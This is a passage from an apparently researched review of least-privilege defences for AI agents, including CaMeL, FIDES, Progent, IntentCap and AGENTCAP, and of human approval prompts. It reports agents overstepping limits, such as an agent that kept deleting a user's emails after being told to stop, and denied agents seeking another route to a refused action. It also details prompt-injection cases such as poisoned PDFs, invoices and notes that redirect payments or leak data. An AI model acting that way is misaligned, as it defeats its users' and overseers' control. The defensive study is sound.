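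Newer models may choose better. The researchers still recommend labels as a supplement to enforcement, because a model can ignore them.

### IntentCap: leases that a model drafts and fixed code checks

IntentCap, the system that Zheng and colleagues propose, replaces standing permissions with short-lived leases. A lease covers one operation on a particular object and sets its arguments, the number of uses and an expiry. In the team's example, a user selects two PDF files and asks an agent to extract their tables, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in a named GitHub repository. To create the issue, the system goes through these steps:

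1. Software labels each input as one of four sources: the user's request, instructions for the workflow, descriptions of the tools, or material found during the work, such as the text of the PDFs.
2. A trusted component takes the limits of the task from the structured parts of the user's request. Here they are the two files, the named repository and any explicit approvals.
3. A language model drafts a lease. It copies the repository's name from the request and records where in the request the name appears. The text of the issue may come from the PDFs.
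4. Fixed code, called the checker, tests whether each field comes from the source that may fill it and whether the lease stays within the user's limits.
5. If the lease passes, the agent creates the issue, and the lease expires after that one use.

If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository and the model copies that name into the lease, the checker rejects the lease because the name isn't in the user's request. It would also catch an innocent mistake, such as the agent taking a table heading for a repository name. The design assumes that an attacker may control the documents and even the drafting model, but not the user's selections or the enforcement software.

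Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on events from four public collections of agent tasks and attacks. It accepted none of the unsafe actions among 3,746 security-sensitive events, and it allowed all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. To test whether the four sources need to be separate, the team treated them all as one trusted source. The checker then wrongly accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. When the team merged only two sources, the checker wrongly accepted 43% to 50%, depending on the pair.

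These figures come from replayed events, so they show that the checker applies its rules correctly. The team has not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent, how well the system resists attackers who adapt to it, or how much delay it adds.

The design is also less convenient. A manager who asks the office assistant to pay the printing bill may not know the printing company's account number, which is on the invoice. IntentCap would not allow the invoice alone to determine where the payment goes, so the manager would have to name the account or approve a way of selecting it.

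### Policies written by people and by models

*AGENTCAP* has people write the rules in advance instead of having a model draft them. In its banking example, the rule for sending money allows two purposes, paying a bill and sending a payment. The agent must check the account balance first, and the recipient must appear in trusted material, such as the user's instruction. If a request meets these conditions, the agent receives a capability token that lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

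When the model requests a payment, it has to state a purpose. The software then makes seven checks in order:

1. Earlier misbehaviour has not led the system to isolate the agent.
2. The requested tool is in the catalogue.
3. Trusted material supports the protected arguments.
4. The rule for the tool allows the stated purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds the permissions that the rule requires first.
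7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination.

If the request passes, the software signs the token, and a separate gateway verifies it before forwarding the call. The trust score starts at 0.8, and each refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7. After three anomalies the score is 0.8 × 0.7³, or about 0.27, which is below the threshold of 0.3 at which the agent loses all its permissions.

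The AGENTCAP team tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks with planted attacks. They wrote the policies from the tool and task descriptions and did not change them after seeing results. They ran each condition once.

| Test | Model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with AGENTCAP | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
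| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Each authorisation step took less than a fifth of a millisecond, so it added little delay. Writing the policies is a bigger burden, because every field of work needs its own. Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to change the model's written answer, which a check on tools cannot prevent. Others succeeded because the policy left an argument or a data source unprotected. The team has not yet tested attackers who adapt to the system.

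Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, has a language model write a policy for each task, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. The software blocks any tool call that matches no rule. For Alice's to-do list, the first policy allows only a search for her email. Once the agent has read the list, the model proposes rules for reading recent mail and posting to Slack.

A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then compares the new policy with the old one. If the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically. If the new policy would allow anything more, somebody has to approve it, unless the operator has chosen to approve or refuse all such changes automatically. The rules for Alice's list therefore need approval. When the agent later learns the user's Slack name, a rule that limits messages to that name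 takes effect at once. If a planted instruction causes the model to propose a rule for sending mail to a stranger, the solver flags it as an expansion.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without making agents less useful, and that only 6% of policy changes there needed approval. The AGENTCAP team's test of Progent was less favourable. With GPT-4o writing the policies, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP did, but the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% under AGENTCAP. The team found that Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because they allowed only arguments that GPT-4o had anticipated from the task. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system and covers one older model.

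### When the model drafts the wrong policy

The main objection to IntentCap and Progent is that both rely on a model to interpret the task, so their policies will inherit the model's errors. The reply is that fixed code limits the damage. In IntentCap, a lease can only narrow what the user has already authorised, so even an attacker who controls the model that drafts the lease cannot add a new destination.

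This reply works well when the outer limit is tight. In the PDF example, the limit is two files and one repository, so a bad lease can do little. But if the limit were everything the user's GitHub token allows, a lease covering all 40 tools in all 50 repositories would not narrow the agent's permissions at all. The checker would still accept it, because it checks only that a lease does not exceed the limit, not that the limit is small.

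The first policy therefore matters most. Progent's solver compares each later policy with the one before it, but it has nothing to compare the first one with. If the model makes the first policy too broad, it stays too broad until a later change narrows it. The ceiling for coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String* has a similar weakness. The model sets the ceiling before reading any outside text, so an attacker's document cannot influence it, but the model can still misjudge the task. IntentCap avoids much of this risk by taking its limits from users' structured selections, but this only helps if those selections are specific.

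A policy that is too narrow makes an agent less useful. The agent either fails at its task or asks for more permissions, and a person may have to decide whether to grant them. A fixed checker cannot tell whether the agent really needs them, because that depends on what the user meant.

Still, a model that drafts rules for fixed code to check is safer than a model that makes the final decision alone. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites results for a classifier that Anthropic uses to approve its coding agent's actions. The classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In IntentCap, a similar mistake in drafting could produce a poor lease, but not one outside the user's limits.

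People make mistakes in policies too. Two rules in an AGENTCAP policy for customer service conflicted, so no agent could get permission to delete a customer's record. The system's analysis software found the conflict before deployment because it could examine the whole policy at once. There is less time for such a review when a model writes the policy during the task.

The case for model-drafted policies is therefore strongest when the threat is an outside attacker and the user has set narrow limits in a form software can read. These policies do not guarantee least privilege, because a lease can stay within the user's limits and still allow more than the task needs.

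### Harmless calls that add up

Checking each call is not enough even if every check is correct. The office assistant's limit of $5,000 applies to each invoice, so ten payments of $4,900 would all pass. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over a whole task.

In a review of work up to mid-2026, Surapani and colleagues identify a related gap, mainly concerning information, which they call missing aggregation bounds. An agent may have permission to read a calendar, a mailbox and a contact list, but together these can reveal a relationship that none of them shows alone. They compare ten families of security mechanism against the need to limit such combinations. They find that two, information-flow control and records of where data came from, partly meet this need, and that the other eight do not meet it at all. They say that a gap in their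 sources does not prove that no solution exists.

A simple total is easy to enforce; for example, the payment tool could refuse to spend more than $20,000 a day. The review found no mechanism that ties the limit on accumulated information to the original task. The right total for the printing bill is the amount of that bill, while a month-end payment run needs far more. Software would have to derive the limit from the user's request, which brings back the problem of interpreting the task.

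Older database defences, which audit queries or add random noise to the answers, do not transfer easily to agents. They assume that the data is fixed and the questions are statistical. An agent combines text from many changing sources, and much of its value comes from doing so.

Some systems forbid particular combinations of permissions. AGENTCAP can deny a permission that would give an agent both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. Iyer and Babu label the risk of individual tools, and they acknowledge that such labels miss dangerous combinations.

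The elastic least privilege proposal by Parkinson and colleagues also takes account of an agent's earlier actions. An agent starts with a few permissions and can lease more within limits that its owner sets. Each leased permission takes up part of a budget while the agent holds it. Permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3, and permission to change settings or access 9.

The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the main example, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send data out. If k of these three are present, the software multiplies the price by:

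1 / (1 − k/3)

The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three conditions is present and 3 when two are, and the software refuses any request that would add the third. Suppose the agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted input. The software then charges 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute for permission to read the code in a public repository. Permission to write there as well adds a way to send data out, so the charge for both permissions is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that sees these rates has a reason to investigate a fault with read access first and ask for write access only when it is ready to make the repair.

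The software keeps a record of the three conditions for the rest of the session, even after a permission has expired, because the model may still have the data it read. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent open private repositories one after another and try to publish their contents. The ban on the combination blocks publication. The budget runs out after eight repositories, and the agent then loses access to all of them.

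The simulation illustrates the proposal but does not test it, because its numbers were chosen to make the behaviour visible. The design works only if every route to a resource passes through the software that issues permissions. The budget limits how long an agent can hold extra permissions, but a leak can take only seconds. The ban would also stop some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner made an exception. Neither the budget nor the ban depends on what the user asked for, so the proposal does not supply the task-based limit that Surapani and colleagues found missing.

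Permissions can also add up across several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes examining a company's agents together, before they start work. Two agents are connected if one can write to something that the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel then scores how far apart in the organisation their permitted actions are. For two actions on different resources, the score is:

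F × 2<sup>−(2D + 1)</sup>

D is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F rises from 1 to 2 as the resources become more sensitive. If only the company as a whole contains both, D is 0 and the score is F/2. If they belong to the same department, one level down, D is 1 and the score is F/8. At equal sensitivity, a link between departments scores four times as high as one within a department.

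The security team chooses a threshold and reviews every connection whose highest score reaches it. If the office assistant can write to a folder that an agent in the personnel department reads, the team would consider what the two could do together. Parisel supports the method with definitions and an example. A high score means that one agent could influence another across a sensitive boundary, but it does not show that data has passed between them. The company could find that out only by tracking the data.

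## Can untrusted text be kept from directing an agent's permissions?

Records of where data came from are also important within a single agent. The office assistant reads emails and invoices from strangers, which may contain prompt injections, and it holds permissions that the strangers lack.

### How a document borrows permissions

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request, the tool descriptions and the text of the invoice in one stream. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *AgentDojo* (2024) that it has no formal way to tell instructions from data. The person who wrote the invoice has no permission to use the payment tool, but gains authority over it if the assistant obeys instructions in the invoice, much as Bob had authority over a file that only Alice had permission to read.

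Surapani and colleagues treat this as a form of the confused deputy problem. They keep two separate records, one of who delegated which permissions to whom and one of where each piece of content came from and where it may go. An inbox appears in both because the agent needs permission to read it and it contains other people's text. A check that uses only the first record would approve a payment prompted by a stranger's invoice.

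Operators cannot simply forbid agents to follow instructions they come across. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent can learn to use a tool only if the tool's documentation affects what the agent does. An agent summarising a software fault may also find that the fault depends on another and sensibly decide to cover both. Whether such a change is welcome depends on who wrote the text that prompted it and how far the agent departs from its original plan. A similar problem arises in web browsers when pages load code from elsewhere. Browsers track each script's source and restrict what it can reach, but current agents lack reliable versions of these safeguards.

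Defences that train a model to ignore planted instructions, or use a detector to find them, have often done well in fixed tests but much worse against attackers who adapt, as Ma, Li and colleagues report in *AutoDojo* (2026). Other designers assume that untrusted text will sometimes fool a model, so they limit what can happen when it does.

### A model that plans and a model that reads

Willison (2023), the developer who coined "prompt injection", proposed one such design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It splits the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may control its output. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

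Suppose a user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as a variable, VAR1, and then have VAR1 summarized. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model, which has handled only the names of the variables, then instructs the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

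One model therefore has the permissions, while the other knows what the email contains. The one exception is that if the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can verify that its answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

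The split also leaves a gap that Willison had not noticed. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model can plan the steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. If somebody has tampered with the notes, that model may return the wrong address, and the document would then go to the wrong person even though the plan never changed.

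### CaMeL: labels that travel with each value

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, identifies that gap and presents CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system built to close it. In CaMeL, capabilities are labels attached to values, rather than abilities or capability tokens. They record such things as where a value came from and who may read it.

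Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a harmless request: find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

1. The planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
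2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter has kept track of how the program obtained each value. Because the address came from the email, it is untrusted too. The subject line and the message are trusted, because the planning model wrote them from the user's request.
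5. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter consults the security policy. The policy always allows fetching mail, but it allows sending only to a trusted recipient. If the user's policy lists Bob's address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user.

The email could not have made this program delete files, because the program has no step that deletes them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. If a program contains a branch such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it today", untrusted data may affect whether the program takes that branch, but it cannot add a new one. The policy check then limits what the program's steps can do with untrusted values.

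For the printing bill, the program would find the invoice, extract the account number and the amount, and call the payment tool. The account number would be untrusted, but a policy could accept it if it matched the company's list of suppliers. This policy is more convenient than IntentCap's rule, but its protection depends on the list.

CaMeL does not try to detect attacks, which is much of its appeal to Willison. He considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. The design can also help with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own machine could read the mail, and the company that supplies the planning model would never receive it.

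Writing the plan as a program also gives security tools something fixed to analyse, which ordinary agents lack. Christodorescu and colleagues caution that this works only if the agent's tools have clear meanings, such as "send an email". An analyst could learn little from a program made of mouse clicks.

CaMeL's policies apply to one moment at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that they offer no general way to state rules about a whole run, such as a requirement that something eventually happen. It adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time, so that software can verify a plan before running it. Schneider's limits on monitors do not apply to checks made before a run.

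### FIDES: keeping the planner's context clean

In the same year, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft took a different approach in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system, FIDES, keeps the usual cycle, in which a model chooses each tool call after the previous one has finished. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data.

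When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was untrusted. Its permitted readers are those who could read every part. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Before a tool call, the software can enforce two basic rules:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
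- Data with permitted readers S may go to recipients R only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

The choice of tool takes its label from everything in the planning model's context. A plain agent with these rules soon becomes useless, because it loses the right to make payments once it reads an outside email. FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If a tool returns something that would make the model's context untrusted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Data that would not change the context's label stays visible, which helps the model plan.

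The software can then apply a more detailed rule to each argument. For example, it might require the choice to send a message and the recipient's name to be trusted, but allow the message itself to include text from a web search.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the content of untrusted text. In one of the team's examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, to create a calendar event. A quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planner receives that answer, a single bit that is very unlikely to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the time and the names into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar without reading its contents.

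FIDES adds the type of a value to its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text, which has no limit. A policy can let a yes or no influence an action while refusing free text from the same source. The team left these restricted answers out of its main tests because few of the tasks needed them.

FIDES formally guarantees only that secret data will not flow directly to people who may not read it. An observer could still infer something about the secrets from which tools the agent calls and in what order. To prevent this, the software would essentially have to refuse every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that can read secrets. That rule would be as strict as the ban on sending messages after reading a file.

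### Simpler designs

Some agents don't need a custom interpreter. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they ask what more limited agents can do safely. They hold as a guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger harmful actions. They describe six ways to achieve this at least partly.

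| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
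| Two models | One model plans and another reads | Supply false values, which the planner passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's wording before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to a manager, an agent using "plan, then execute" first commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the manager. Text in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add a third call, but it can change the email's contents. An action selector prevents that too, but it can do little more than direct a customer to the right page.

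Meta's rule is simpler still, because it applies to a whole session and needs no labels. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does. Meta's rule builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Willison acknowledges that his version covers only data theft. Meta's third property includes making changes, so its rule also covers harms such as an unwanted payment. The elastic least privilege proposal by Parkinson and colleagues forbids much the same combination.

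The office assistant has all three properties. The company could remove the first by letting it read mail only from suppliers it trusts, or restrict the third by having a person approve each payment. Without access to the bank, the assistant couldn't do its job.

The rule also requires the same caution for every action once a session has all three properties, whereas CaMeL could still pay a listed supplier automatically after reading a stranger's email. Meta says that following the rule is not enough, since an agent can still make mistakes or hold excessive permissions, and users may approve warnings without thinking.

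### What the tests found

Most of the published results come from AgentDojo, which simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. The first version has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Ordinary code judges the outcome by inspecting the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts and files. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

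The code measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes properly during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. The best models of 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack.

A simple defence in that first study had the model choose the tools it would need before reading any outside text, and the software then disabled the rest. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%, but it could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack.

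Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare FIDES with a plain agent, both running on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each completed when not under attack, averaged over five runs.

| Setting | Plain agent, no policy checks | Plain agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
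| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding data was not enough by itself. No attacks succeeded against either system once the checks were on. AgentDojo's code had counted three successes against FIDES, but the team inspected them and concluded that they were not real violations.

With FIDES, the checks thus interfered less with task completion everywhere except in travel, where many tools could safely run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the plain agent with checks rose from 8% to 16%.

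The labels in this test were unusually good. The team marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company would have to decide which fields to trust without knowing where attacks will appear.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) independently tested CaMeL in *The LLMbda Calculus*, rerunning it on AgentDojo's banking tasks alongside their own agent, RANDORI. The table below shows their results with GPT-5.2. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack, and the last column counts only attacked runs that finished.

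| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policy checks | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI, checks always on | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

The margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more, so RANDORI's lead over CaMeL without checks is weak evidence that it performs better. On another model, MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL without checks was slightly ahead. But with its checks on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs on both models.

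Few attacks succeeded even without checks because fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop the attacks in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack. Those attacks needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. Only the other 47 combinations properly tested the labels and policies, so a high overall score is weak evidence that they work.

RANDORI gets more done because its plan can endorse a particular untrusted value, which means treating it as trusted. The model has to make the endorsement before it reads any outside data. When the team removed this option, another model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed its task in 30 of 48 runs, down from 36. The option also adds risk. Both successful attacks on RANDORI occurred on a task in which the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file described.

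Other systems show a similar loss. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which enforces comparable policies by checking the types in an agent's program. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

This suggests that better models will recover only part of the loss. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a document says, the document has to direct the agent's permissions, and no label can show whether its author deserves that trust. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on such requests than on requests that name the action. So information-flow rules tend to block the tasks where an agent without them is most exposed to attack.

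Limits on an agent's actions can still work when attackers adapt. In the same study, five defences stopped almost all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Only Progent, which restricts tool calls to those allowed by a policy for the task, also stopped almost all the adaptive attacks.

CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. These were the largest increases among the defences compared. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, because the model has to write a whole program, sometimes rewrite it after errors, and call the quarantined model.

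This may be harder for small models. *CapLite* (2026) presents a defence for them in which the model writes none of the security rules. Without any defence, the eight small models in one of its tests completed 47.2% of AgentDojo's tasks on average, and 16.9% of attacks succeeded.

### Where the guarantee stops

If the labels, the policy and the interpreter are all correct, untrusted text cannot add an action to CaMeL's plan or supply a value that the policy reserves for trusted sources, however persuasive the text is.

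The guarantee does not make the content true. Costa and colleagues note that text in an email could lead the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver to the right person. Similarly, the office assistant would pay an invoice that stated the wrong amount if the supplier was on the list and the sum was below $5,000. A stricter policy could require the amount to come from a trusted source, but then the manager would have to type it in.

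These designs also treat whatever the user types as a genuine instruction, so they do not stop an employee from misusing the assistant. They offer little protection if somebody tricks the employee into pasting in a stranger's text, though the context minimisation pattern addresses some cases of this. A model can also misread an honest request, and the labels will not reveal the mistake.

Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's tracking software that could let secrets out. Their own language has a computer-checked proof of a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing a program's untrusted input cannot change the probability of any trusted result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during a task, but not errors such as a plan endorsing the wrong value or a developer labeling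 a source incorrectly.

A system of secure agents may not itself be secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others, each protected by CaMeL. The receiving agent treats its parent's message as a trusted user request. If the message contains text from an outside document, that text is no longer labelled as untrusted. They showed that CaMeL's security guarantee fails for almost any such system that reads untrusted data.

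Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and passes the labels along with the values. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks under multi-CaMeL, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. The tests used no security policies, so the results cover which actions the agents took, not where they sent data.

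Policies remain the hardest part because somebody has to write them and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledged this burden, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, said he struggles with such rules himself. If a policy allows every address in the user's contact list, anyone who can add a contact can choose a recipient. If it allows too few, CaMeL will keep asking the user to decide.

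## Does human approval keep the decision with people?

CaMeL asks the user when its policy does not settle a matter, but other agents ask far more often. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default for approval to write any file or run any command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

### How an approval creates a permission

In an approval step, the model requests a tool call and the harness holds the call until a person answers. Suppose the manager must approve every payment the office assistant makes. The assistant finds the printing bill, fills in the payee and the amount, and waits. It knows how to pay, but it may do so only after the manager approves, and the approval covers only that payment. If the manager does not answer, the assistant should pause, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

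The approval step has to be built into the software, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Approval keeps the decision with a person only if:

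- the reviewer understands what the action will do, given what the agent has already done;
- the reviewer has time to examine the request;
- the reviewer can refuse, and the refusal holds;
- the software carries out exactly what the reviewer saw.

Denying a request may not stop an agent, because agents usually look for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that this is often useful, for instance when the agent can manage without a sensitive file. It is a problem when the person objected to the action's purpose, as when the manager refuses a payment and the assistant then asks the clerk to make it.

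In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recommend meeting the last condition by showing the reviewer the tool, file and recipient that the software recorded, not the agent's description of them. The software should check again if any of these change after the review.

### What the prompt shows

Many approval prompts give reviewers too little information to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, and prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files were a factor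 in 31.

Even an accurate approval prompt can mislead if it covers only the next step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

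The team tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
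| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but reviewers took about twice as long. After adjustment, stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. Real reviewers would see far fewer violations than these volunteers did, and might pay less attention.

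### How people answer

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study of whether people notice dangerous commands they are asked to approve. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the commands that it allowed.

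The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than most developers to be careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify making automated review the default. Still, many of its customers had already stopped reviewing commands one by one. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

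Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets such habits more favourably. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

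The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Their repeated approvals may therefore reflect fatigue or a deadline more than trust. When an action takes effect at once, watching it is a weaker safeguard than approving it beforehand, since a manager who interrupts the office assistant after a payment may not get the money back.

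In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Participants nevertheless reported a high sense of control.

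Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A person who knowingly approves an extra step expands what the assistant is authorised to do, and the experiment could not always distinguish that from inattention.

### Deference to automated advice

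An approval prompt is also an implicit recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Refusing an agent's request often takes extra effort too, because someone then has to find another way to do the work.

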